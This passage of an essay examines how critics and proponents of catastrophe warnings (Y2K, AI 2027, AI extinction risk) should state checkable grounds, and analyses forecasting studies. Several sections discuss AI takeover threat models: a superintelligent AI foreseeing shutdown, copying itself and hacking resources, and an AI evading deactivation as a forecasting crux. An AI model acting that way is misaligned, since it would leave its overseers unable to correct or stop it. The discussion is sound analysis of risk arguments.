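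Quiggin found many countries and organisations that had done little to prepare for Y2K. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem. The American and Australian governments partly carried out plans to withdraw embassy staff from some unprepared countries, which then had no serious trouble. Small businesses and schools that had done nothing reopened with few problems. Many organisations had also begun their 2000 financial year during 1999. One consultancy had estimated that 35% of failures would come in 1999, implying about twice as many in 2000, but nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999.

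Supporters of the repairs answer that these places had in fact benefited from repairs. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* says that large companies in Italy and Spain had worked on the problem even though their governments were less publicly active, and that countries which started early helped the others. The Senate committee found the lack of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising" and suggested that late starters had learned from early ones and done more in the last two months than outsiders realised. Some had just set their clocks back. Failures may also have gone unreported. The committee counted 32 countries that officially reported no incidents, although many incidents there had reached the news. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Bennett said that people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk.

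The warnings claimed that engineers had to check vast numbers of devices one by one. Quiggin replied that, if so, late starters could hardly have copied the work, and that if copying was effective, Australia could have waited and copied too.

One part of the Y2K warning was clearly exaggerated. In late 1998 and early 1999, people projected that 2–3% of the chips built into equipment such as lifts would fail. Tests later in 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Repairs can't explain the difference, because the lower figure came from testing the chips. Old payroll and accounting systems did store years as two digits, and repairing them may well have prevented a great deal of trouble, although most of it might have been cheap to fix afterwards.

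Managers had little reason to find out whether full Y2K repairs were necessary. Quiggin points out in *Y2K* that anyone who argued for waiting risked blame if a system failed, while anyone who argued for full repairs could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. After the date passed, he writes, "everyone claimed victory".

### AI 2027, graded by its authors

AI 2027 is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over programming and then AI research, and become superintelligent during 2027. In one of its two endings, they later wipe out humanity. The scenario includes many dated predictions so that people can check whether events are following it.

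On 12 February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, they expected the rise from automated programming to superintelligence to come between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

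The authors graded their own predictions, which gave them a reason to be generous, but their method of averaging lowered their score. They averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging all 15 individually would have given 75%.

The individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, the best score was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. Flaws in the test also made it a less reliable way to grade that prediction. Eleven days after the grades were published, OpenAI released an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty checks that reject correct answers. That is about 16% of the whole test, so a model that solved every problem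 might still have scored only about 84%.

Sometimes the prediction itself was unclear. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest task, in skilled human working time, that a system can complete at a set success rate. At the 80% success rate, progress was 1.04 times the pace in one AI 2027 trajectory and 0.66 times the pace in another, which came from a published graph that contained an error.

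Outsiders disagreed about how to read the grades. The blog Second Thoughts pointed to a grade of 17% for the predictions about how much AI would speed up AI research. One of the authors replied that the grade was for how fast the speed-up was growing, not its size. He said it was so low mostly because he and his co-authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. He added that revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction since the grading.

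Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* raises a different difficulty. Two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, because one of them thinks benchmarks are weak evidence of its arrival. A score that misses their forecast is about as likely on either view, so it counts against the forecast but does little to show whose timeline is right.

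If 2027 ends without superintelligence, that will not refute *AI 2027* outright. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that he and his coauthors had made the story as plausible as they could at that level of detail, and that its timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. A median means a 50% chance by that date. Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". A year-end without superintelligence would favor a critic who gave its arrival by then a 0.1% chance over someone who gave it 50% by about 2 to 1, and over someone who gave it 30% by about 1.4 to 1.

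That result would also concern only the speed of progress, but the danger in the scenario comes from systems that merely appear to share their developers' aims. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong.

At least one critic also registered a forecast, having decided that he couldn't gloat at the end of 2027 without one. *My AI Predictions for 2027* calls the scenario "way off" and predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully self-improving by then and that nothing particularly scary will have happened. Two people could easily disagree about whether those predictions came true, so they need a resolution rule as much as the scenario does. Optimists' forecasts can fail too. *2025 in AI predictions* records one forecaster's 60% chance that a model would solve a Millennium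 Prize problem in mathematics in 2025. None did, which favours a critic who put the chance at 0.1% over that forecaster by 2.5 to 1.

### "Doomsayers have always been wrong"

Critics often collect failed warnings and conclude that the latest one will fail too. Reason's obituary of Ehrlich includes some of these warnings, such as a 1970 prediction by S. Dillon Ripley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, that 75–80% of animal species would be extinct by 1995.

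Such a list is evidence, but good warnings also mostly turn out to be false alarms. Someone who correctly gives ten independent disasters a 10% chance each will see none of them happen 35% of the time. Suppose a critic finds fifty past warnings that resemble the present one, though which warnings count as similar is disputable. If all fifty were false alarms, the true rate of disaster could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. The critic would need about 3,000 warnings, all false alarms, to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the threshold for lowering the reservoir behind the engineer's dam.

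A critic who counts failed warnings should also count failed reassurances, because a list of only one side's mistakes can't show which side makes more of them. British ministers said there was no evidence that beef was dangerous, and NASA's managers estimated that one shuttle launch in 100,000 would end in disaster.

A bad record is better evidence about the forecaster than about the risk. Ehrlich repeatedly expressed near-certainty about things that didn't happen, so his confidence should have carried less weight each time. In the extreme case, an inspector condemns 90% of the dams that will fail and 90% of those that will hold, so his warning about a dam should leave our estimate of its risk unchanged rather than lower it.

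A failed forecast also counts against others made by the same method, to the extent that they share its errors. Sagan's forecast used the methods behind nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would cool the Earth after a nuclear war. Recent calculations had assumed that 3–10% of burning petroleum turns into soot. Hobbs and Radke measured 0.3–0.6% in the combined smoke over Kuwait, and 1.6% and 2.8% at two burning pools of oil. They thought the pools were a better model for most oil fires in a nuclear war, and concluded that the calculations might assume too much soot. But a nuclear war would produce over a hundred times as much smoke as the Kuwait fires, and burning cities might send it much higher, so the Kuwait measurements correct some of the theory's numbers but don't refute it.

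The failure of one warning is little reason to doubt another that rests on different methods. In *An echo of Y2K* (Crooked Timber, 2009), Quiggin, who had rightly doubted the Y2K warnings, refused to treat climate change as another Y2K. He wrote that governments had made the big Y2K decisions on the basis of anecdotes and consultants' reports, with nothing like the scientific literature on climate.

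When people act on a warning, the absence of a disaster doesn't show whether the warning was right. If an engineer warns that a dam has a 10% chance of failing and the owner drains the reservoir, the dam will hold either way, so her warning counts as neither a false alarm nor a success. She can guard against the dispute by stating two probabilities beforehand, one if the water stays high and one if the owner lowers it. People can then compare the first with how often similar dams failed when their owners did nothing. Without this comparison, or a measurement of the danger before anyone acted on it, the claim that draining the reservoir prevented a failure is as hard to check as the claim that the dam would have held anyway.

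Nobody can ever point to a warning of human extinction that came true, because nobody would be left to do so. Historians would therefore compile the same list of false alarms whether humanity had been lucky ten times or had never been in danger. This effect, called observation selection, also weakens the evidence from the Earth's own survival.

Even if a warning of extinction can't itself be tested, the reasoning behind it usually implies other things that people would live to see, such as a population of 25 billion in 2020, smoke in the stratosphere or a test score of 85% by the middle of 2025. A critic can ask for these predictions in advance. If someone claims to know how the world will end but can't name any, the critic has very little to check.

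## What a stated basis contains and a bare denial lacks

A critic who asks for predictions that he can check should be ready to give some himself. If he says only that a warning is wrong, without grounds that another person could check, he has made a bare denial. It may be true. But the person who gave the warning can't look for the mistake in it, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the critic judged well or was lucky. A critic who states his basis gives five things:

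1. which sense of "wrong" he means
2. his own probability, and the period it covers
3. the evidence or comparison class behind that probability
4. the point at which he leaves his opponent's argument
5. an observation that would change his mind

### Two replies to the engineer

Suppose two critics write to the local newspaper about the engineer's warning that the dam has a 10% chance of failing within ten years. One writes:

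> This is alarmist nonsense. Anyone who knows the dam can see that it is perfectly sound, and the engineer can't prove otherwise. People should ignore her.

The other writes:

> The engineer's estimate of a 10% chance that the dam fails in the next ten years is too high. I put it at about 2%. I accept her starting figure of 1 in 100 for dams of this type and age, but we disagree about the seepage. She thinks seepage is 11 times as common in dams that are going to fail as in dams that are not. I think it is only twice as common, because in the state's records for dams on limestone, like this one, inspectors had found seepage at 40% of those that failed within ten years and 20% of those that held. If a filter placed in the seep collects soil from the core, I will accept her 10%.

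The first critic may know far more about dams, but readers can't tell from his letter. He says the dam is sound and also that the engineer can't prove otherwise, which are two of the five things a critic can mean by "wrong". Because he doesn't choose between them, he can defend the easier claim whenever somebody challenges the harder one.

The second critic's number lets readers compare his view with the cost of acting. Lowering the reservoir was worth the money at any probability above 0.1%, and his estimate of 2% is twenty times that. He has given the town a reason to do what the engineer wants, perhaps without meaning to. Readers couldn't have worked this out if he had written only "too high". The period matters just as much, because a 2% chance of failure *each year* adds up to about 18% over ten years, nearly twice the engineer's figure.

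He also tells her where to find the records. When she looks, she might discover that they cover only ten limestone dams, of which five failed and five held. His 40% would then be two dams and his 20% would be one, which is weak evidence against her larger sample. If he hadn't cited the records, she could only have repeated that her figures were better.

He accepts her 1 in 100, so they don't spend an evening arguing about the age of the dam. He also names the filter, so the owner knows which test is worth paying for. The observation that would change his mind has to be one that people could make in time to act. "I'll change my mind if the dam fails" technically meets the requirement, but it would come too late to help the town.

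Some critics rely on a measured trend, such as gauge readings that show a dam wall moving only a millimetre a year. This is a good basis if the critic also says how fast the wall would have to move to worry him, and why the gauge would show that the dam was about to fail. If soil is washing out from deep inside the dam, for example, the top of the wall may hardly move until just before it fails.

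A critic doesn't always owe all five parts. Someone who claims only that the engineer has published no evidence doesn't need to give his own probability, as long as he says that is his only claim.

### Four arguments from one podcast

Most public rejections of warnings about AI are more than bare denials but leave out at least one of these parts. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments about AI that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. Two models worked separately from a summary of each interview, and a third compared their results. The models listed the premises a guest had stated and any others the argument needed. Guests left at least one premise unstated for 76% of their conclusions, even though the podcast's interviews often last two or three hours.

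The extracted premises are paraphrases, and the speakers might not accept all of them. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but the students compared the arguments with the summaries, which language models had also written.

The table applies the same test to two critics and two people who warn of catastrophe, using their arguments as Truong and colleagues reconstruct them.

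| | Yann LeCun (critic) | Marc Andreessen (critic) | Roman Yampolskiy (warns) | Eliezer Yudkowsky (warns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable | Arguments for extinction are unfounded speculation | Nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent AI | A sufficiently intelligent AI with the wrong goals will escape control |
| Probability and period | None | None | No probability; "permanent" | None |
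| Evidence or comparison | Jet engines; past defences against new technology | Faults in the opponents' arguments | Perpetual motion machines; bugs in all complex software | Security holes; AI systems trained on computers with internet access |
| Where he leaves the other side | AI will arrive gradually, and good systems can stop bad ones | The claims are untestable and contradict one another | Extinction allows no second chance | No point named |
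| What would change his mind | Not stated | By implication, a testable hypothesis | Not stated | Not stated |

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". That quote alone is a bare denial. On the podcast he offered much more, and the reconstruction of his argument has fifteen premises. Truong and colleagues trace his disagreement with Yampolskiy to three questions: whether AI will become powerful gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good AI systems can stop rogue ones, and whether past successes with countermeasures are evidence about a disaster that allows no second chance.

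These questions are cruxes, or nearly so, because an answer to one could change a party's forecast. Truong and colleagues call them researchable, which seems right for the first. Nobody can observe the third directly, but researchers could study how often a new technology's first serious failure was small enough to survive. Such a study would also test LeCun's comparison with jet engines. Engineers made jets safe over decades by improving faulty designs, so the comparison supports him only if AI's early faults are survivable too.

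His reasons are also less independent than they appear. He expects good AI systems to defeat rogue ones, and he expects designers to be able to build obedience into AI. If he is wrong about obedience, there may be no reliably good systems to defeat the rogue ones. The largest gap is that he gives no probability. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% could honestly call a 50% estimate "overstated", and so could someone who puts it at one in a million.

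The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen mainly objects that the claim of extinction risk is unsupported. He therefore doesn't need a forecast of his own, but he does need to describe the other side's arguments accurately. He says they lack testable hypotheses. This is a fair criticism of the last step of Yudkowsky's argument, in which an escaped AI kills everyone, but it is less fair to the earlier steps, because researchers can test whether a system deceives its operators or finds holes in a network's security.

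Andreessen also accuses his opponents of contradicting themselves, because they imagine a machine clever enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind rule-following derails it. This would be a stronger objection, since a story that contradicts itself can't be true. But a machine might understand what people want and have no inclination to provide it, as a swindler understands honesty. There is a contradiction only if anything so clever must share our aims, which is what the two sides disagree about. Yudkowsky's argument, as reconstructed, doesn't mention bugs or blind rule-following.

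The warnings are just as incomplete. Yampolskiy argues that controlling a superintelligent AI for ever would require software that runs for a century or more without a single bug, which nobody has ever achieved. He may be right that nobody can guarantee safety, but that is compatible with almost any level of risk. If an AI system had a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance over a century would be about 1%. At 1% a year, it would be about 63%. He would have to say how likely a bug is to be fatal before a critic could dispute his forecast.

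Yudkowsky gives a sequence of events, so a critic can say which one he doubts. But he applies it to a "sufficiently" intelligent AI without saying how intelligent that is, so if a system tries to escape and fails, he can reply that it wasn't intelligent enough. His conclusion also assumes an AI that already has the wrong goals, and doesn't estimate how likely that is. He argues for this assumption elsewhere, and a fair critic would look for the fuller argument before objecting, just as a fair critic of LeCun would look beyond his remark to the BBC. The title of Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a bare assertion, but the book gives reasons for it.

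Unlike LeCun, the economist Paul Krugman said what might change his mind, though he was discussing jobs. He rejected a universal basic income because he didn't see robots taking all our jobs, and said he might reconsider if they really were. The condition is clear, but it comes late, since people would have needed the income for years by the time robots had taken every job. He gave little evidence for the denial itself, at least in the reconstruction, where it rests on what he does and doesn't see happening.

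### Pinker's chapter and a reply that checked the footnotes

In a chapter on existential threats in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that when somebody gives an extreme event a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001, the number is mostly a measure of that person's confidence, because we can't replay history thousands of times and count how often the event occurs. He adds that such numbers tend to be too high, since people overestimate dangers that come easily to mind and pay more attention to bad news than to good.

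This tells readers what "wrong" means and gives a reason, but the two halves of the argument need different support. If nobody can measure the risk, nobody can show that the forecasts are inflated by comparing them with the true figure, so Pinker needs evidence that the errors run mainly in one direction. Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, looked for that evidence. In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, Torres says that Pinker's footnote leads to six pages of his earlier book that mention neither bias. Torres also lists errors that would make people underestimate the danger, such as overconfidence and the observation selection that affects evidence from our own survival.

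Pinker's main historical case is the year-2000 computer problem, which he ranks barely above the warnings of a prophet with a sandwich board. Torres followed Pinker's footnote for this claim, too, and found a short *New York Times* article saying that much of the alarm was overblown but some concerns were legitimate. Pinker's conclusion was more modest than his treatment of the evidence might suggest. He wrote that the episode doesn't make every warning a false alarm, but does show that people are vulnerable to "techno-apocalyptic delusions".

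Pinker and Torres hardly disagree about probability in one passage. Pinker writes that all we know about the most extreme events is that very bad things can happen. Torres replies that this is enough to justify spending modest sums on preventing them. Torres's claim is about how likely a catastrophe must be to justify action, and Pinker could accept it without raising any probability estimate.

Torres could find these faults only because Pinker had cited his sources. A writer who had just called the warnings hysterical would have given Torres nothing to check. Readers who count mistakes may therefore wrongly rate a critic who cites sources below one who only denies the claim.

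### Three popular objections, written out in full

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, noted that critics of warnings about AI existential risk had mostly responded in the press and seldom in academic journals. They rewrote three common objections as premises leading to a conclusion, then assessed the arguments. They did not claim that any particular critic would accept every premise in these reconstructions.

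Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for the *distraction argument*, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Critics who make this argument say such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and leads companies and politicians to concentrate on the future. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the popularity of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. Interest in AI ethics, measured by internet searches, held steady or grew.

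That evidence is thin, because a few laws and search trends can't show what would have happened if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that some trade-offs are real, since measures against biased data may do nothing about a loss of control. But they have shown what an answer would look like, and a defender of the argument could reply with better figures on funding or legislation. Even if he won, he would have shown nothing about how likely extinction is, because discussing one real danger can still distract people from another.

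The *argument from human frailty* is that AI becomes dangerous only through familiar human failings such as carelessness, greed and malice. Since we already have reasons to guard against these, the argument goes, we need few extra resources for scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who each behave responsibly but whose separate discoveries are dangerous in combination. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is a human failing too. But if he answers every example this way, his premise becomes true of any harm from any technology, and no observation could count against it. Andreessen criticized warnings of extinction for being unfalsifiable in the same way.

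The *checkpoints argument* comes closest to a forecast. Its supporters grant that a superintelligent AI might have goals that conflict with ours, but expect people to have several chances to stop it by refusing to build it, keeping control of the resources it needs, denying it weapons, or switching it off. Pinker's version is "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one."

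This seems sound as advice, but as a reason to expect safety it depends on two further premises, which Swoboda and colleagues identify. Developers must recognise that a system is dangerous before they finish it, and everyone able to build it must then hold back. As evidence against the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues note that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that an open letter requested in 2023. This is weak evidence, since a company might ignore a general appeal and still stop work on a system that had alarmed its own staff. A critic who relies on checkpoints should say what would make developers stop and how confident he is that they all would, because showing that people *can* prevent a disaster does not establish how likely they are to do so.

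Swoboda and colleagues are less careful about the later checkpoints. They say a superintelligent AI would foresee an attempt to switch it off, copy itself elsewhere and hack into whatever it needed. They support this largely with a definition, on which a superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. A system that fit this definition probably could do these things, but the definition doesn't establish whether anyone will build one, or whether people will first have to deal with weaker systems that they can still switch off. Swoboda and colleagues would need their own forecast to show that those checkpoints will fail.

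### Why a motive is not a basis

Several people in these disputes have tried to explain their opponents' views. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru pointed out that some of those warning about extinction had invested heavily in AI companies, and the *Nature* editorial said that such warnings serve technology firms. Torres concludes from Pinker's one-sided account of the year-2000 problem that Pinker "has an agenda".

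A motive can make someone's word weaker evidence. Suppose a repair company pays the engineer, and as a result she would issue warnings for 60% of the dams that will fail and 50% of those that won't. Her warning alone then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, and raises a prior probability of 1% to about 1.2%. But anyone can see the cloudy water at the foot of the dam, and if her seepage figures come from public records, they still have a likelihood ratio of 11, whoever pays her.

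Her motive matters more if she collected the evidence herself and nobody else has seen it, because she might have left out dams that didn't support her claim. A critic who suspects this should ask for her data or repeat the inspection. Even if her evidence is worthless, the probability falls only to the initial 1%.

Motives are also easy to find on every side. The owner of the dam saves money if nobody lowers the reservoir. LeCun worked for a company that builds AI, and Andreessen invests in such companies. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper on popular objections, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter asking for a pause. None of this shows whether jet engines are a good comparison or whether the distraction argument has a false premise.

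The same motive can sometimes explain opposite statements. Gebru's remark suggests that companies gain from talk of extinction because it makes their products seem powerful. Swoboda and colleagues answer that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down their dangers to avoid regulation. If the desire for profit is as likely to make an executive exaggerate the risk as minimise it, it gives us no reason to adjust the executive's estimate in either direction.

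The *New York Times* article was more balanced than Pinker's account of it. That was a better argument for Torres than an appeal to Pinker's agenda, because a reader can confirm it without knowing Pinker's intentions.

### When a short answer is enough

It usually takes longer to refute a claim than to make one. The programmer Alberto Brandolini joked in 2013 that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. Nobody has measured the ratio, but Torres's reply to Pinker includes a good example. Pinker had taken two sentences about the seductions of apocalyptic thinking from a magazine article and attributed them to "the engineer Eric Zencey". Torres traced the quotation to a 1988 essay and wrote to Zencey, who turned out to be a political economist. Zencey answered that the quotation was accurate but "taken completely out of context".

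Nobody can answer every claim fully. If a state dam office receives 300 warnings a year and each takes three working days to answer fully, it needs about four people working on nothing else. When a warning offers no evidence, the office may reasonably reply, "You have given us no reason to change the estimate in our last inspection report." This brief reply isn't a bare denial, because the report contains the estimate and the grounds for it. The office has also claimed no more than it can support. Brandolini's complaint applies to critics too, since calling a warning alarmist takes a few seconds and showing that it isn't takes much longer.

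A critic can also save time by citing somebody else's refutation. If an opponent finds a mistake in it, the critic must repair it or give up the point. The refutation must also address the warning he is rejecting. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish disasters in which an AI pursues goals of its own from those in which people misuse it, perhaps to make a biological weapon. A critic who cites a convincing reply to Yudkowsky's escape scenario hasn't answered a warning about misuse.

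Readers still have to check that the source supports the claim. Pinker suggested that after a disaster people might grow food under lamps powered by nuclear fusion or synthesise it in factories, and cited a book by David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce. A relevant objection is that, as Torres reports, the book describes growing ordinary food under such lamps as too inefficient and expensive. Denkenberger also told Torres that Pinker was too dismissive of the risks from technology, but that doesn't discredit the citation, because the book can be right about emergency food even if Denkenberger is more worried than Pinker.

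An expert may not need to give reasons if people know how often her similar judgments have been right. Suppose an inspector has said "it will hold" about 1,000 dams, and two failed within ten years. If the new dam resembles the others, her word alone supports a probability of failure within ten years of about 0.2%. A professor famous for his research on concrete has no such record, so the town should ask him for his reasons.

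For extinction from AI, no expert has a record like the inspector's. LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, yet Hinton thinks the danger is serious and LeCun does not. Swoboda and colleagues observe that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Both men have spent decades testing how neural networks learn, so their word should count for a lot on that subject and for much less on whether rival companies will cooperate.

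Torres relies on a different group of experts, citing an informal survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in which the median estimate of the probability of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. Torres thinks it would be anti-intellectual to ignore these experts. They know the arguments, which is a good reason to read their work, but they have no record of forecasting such events either, and people who already think extinction is likely are probably more inclined to study it. The survey is therefore some evidence that the risk deserves attention, but it does little to show that the risk is 19% rather than 2%.

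Even an eminent critic is more useful if he gives a reason. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, dismissed Elon Musk's fears about AI because, according to a news report's headline, Musk was not a computer scientist. Schmidt also asked whether people wouldn't notice that an AI was trying to kill them, and then turn off the computers. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk. His new concern was mainly that people would misuse AI, while his earlier remark was about machines acting on their own, so he might still believe the reason he gave in 2016. We can see this because he stated it. Anyone who had relied on his credentials in 2016 would have to conclude that he had reversed himself.

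## Forecasting studies in which sceptics had to give reasons

Few critics volunteer a probability and an observation that would change it. In experiments by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, sceptics about AI risk had to give a probability and explain it to people who disagreed. In one study, they also had to say what would change their estimate.

### The 2022 tournament

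From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Rose Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about political events less than two years away. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, so anyone who thought the others were wrong had a reason to explain why. The reward for accuracy couldn't apply directly to the most important question, whether humanity would go extinct, because no one who correctly predicted extinction would be alive to collect it.

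The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, which need not kill everyone, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, reports that the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, and that few people changed their forecasts. Even the superforecasters' more sceptical 0.38% implies about 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion.

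Some readers blamed the tournament for the lack of agreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, collects their complaints. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. If these critics were right, better-informed people with more time might have agreed.

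### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained themselves well. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them. Because the institute chose the two groups for their opposing views, we can't infer from the size of the gap between them how common either view is.

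The sceptics worked harder than critics usually do, spending a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the worried group. They read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and the two summarised each other's views.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, left fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

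Little of even that small convergence came from the discussions. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned a fact that a sceptic might have raised, about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap either. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the lists largely matched. For example, both groups listed "killing everyone is hard" among the sceptics' best points. The researchers concede that people can summarise an argument without grasping its full force, but the matching lists make it difficult to dismiss the sceptics as people who had never heard the case for worry.

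Neither group met its burden of proof under Walton's definition, which requires reasonably persuading the other side, although each had given the other plenty to examine. If a critic's duty were to convince his opponent, almost nobody in a dispute like this could fulfil it, whereas people can state grounds that an opponent can check.

### How to measure a crux

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 questions that might be cruxes, most of them about events before 2030, and all participants answered the most promising ones. For each question, they estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated each person's probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen. They could do this because a person's current forecast must equal the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probabilities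 that the event does and does not happen.

In one of the report's examples, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She also thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, in which case she would say 28%. Her forecast if this does not happen must be:

(20% − 0.35 × 28%) ÷ 0.65 = 15.7%

The study measures a question's *value of information* by how much of a person's uncertainty the answer is expected to remove. A question that settled whether the catastrophe will happen would score 100%, but questions with much lower scores can still change a forecast noticeably. Alice's question scores about 2%, and the answer would move her estimate from 20% to either 28% or 15.7%. The median score for each participant's best question was 5.3% in the worried group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

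As with Hickman's imagined sceptic, a low forecast limits the chance a forecaster can give to later making a much higher one. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance that he will later put it at 1%. His reluctance to expect a large change follows arithmetically from his forecast, though the forecast itself could still be wrong.

The sceptics would mostly change their forecasts if they saw AI do something dangerous. The median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to about 1% if an AI had, by itself, intentionally swung a democratic election. The worried group cared more about alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people intend. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a solution in principle, the worried group's median forecast would fall to 2%, while the median sceptic's would not change.

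The answers to six questions would not change the forecast of the median person in either group. These included whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require tests before companies released AI systems. People who debate AI risk by arguing about economic growth may be discussing something that neither side's forecast depends on. A longer-term question, whether world output would rise by more than 15% in some year before 2070, did matter to many participants, but they disagreed about its implications. Such growth would make ten participants more worried and eight less worried, while four wouldn't change their forecasts.

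Each group had eleven people, so much of the ranking of questions could be due to chance. The answers could also depend on how long people thought. One question asked about two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, the worried group's median forecast of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37%. When the researchers asked again and allowed an hour, the median was 17%, below the group's starting forecast. Some worried participants also said that new policies would hardly change their forecasts, then lowered them within weeks because of new interest in policy.

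### Blake, Yael and a 22.7-point gap

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar project would conclude that the most advanced AI models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. METR, which was called ARC Evals at the time of the study, tests AI systems.

The report illustrates this with a sceptic it calls Blake and a worried participant it calls Yael.

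| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To find the expected gap, the researchers needed a single probability of "yes". They took the geometric mean of the two people's odds, the square root of their product, which corresponds to about 22.2%:

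0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

On this simple calculation, the question closes about one point of the gap, or 4.6%. The published figure is 5.35%, because Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement in a way that also counts how many times larger one forecast is than the other. For forecasts p and q, a formula that fits their description is:

disagreement = (p − q) × ln(odds of p ÷ odds of q)

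This gives 1.13 now, 1.60 after a yes and 0.92 after a no. The weighted average of the last two is 1.07, which is about 5.3% less than 1.13 and matches the published figure apart from rounding. The report's expected gap of 21.48 points seems to be 22.7 reduced by that percentage.

Blake would expect the two forecasts to move closer together, but Yael wouldn't. Her forecast already allows for both answers, so she can't expect it to fall on average, and by her probabilities the average gap stays at 22.7 points. Blake thinks a yes is less likely than she does, so he expects her forecast to fall to about 21.1% on average. The expected convergence comes from giving some weight to his view of what will happen by 2030.

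The question is therefore mainly a test of the worried side. A no would lower Yael's forecast by 3.5 points, while a yes would raise it by more than seven, widening her disagreement with Blake. Blake hardly moves either way, so he does not meet a critic's duty to name something that would change his mind with this question. The median sceptic does better, and would raise his forecast tenfold after a yes, from 0.1% to 1%. One sceptic, James, gave three reasons why a yes would not alarm him, each of which his opponents can dispute. The models might have the three abilities only in a weak form, nothing in the question requires them to harm anyone, and people would probably respond with stronger safeguards.

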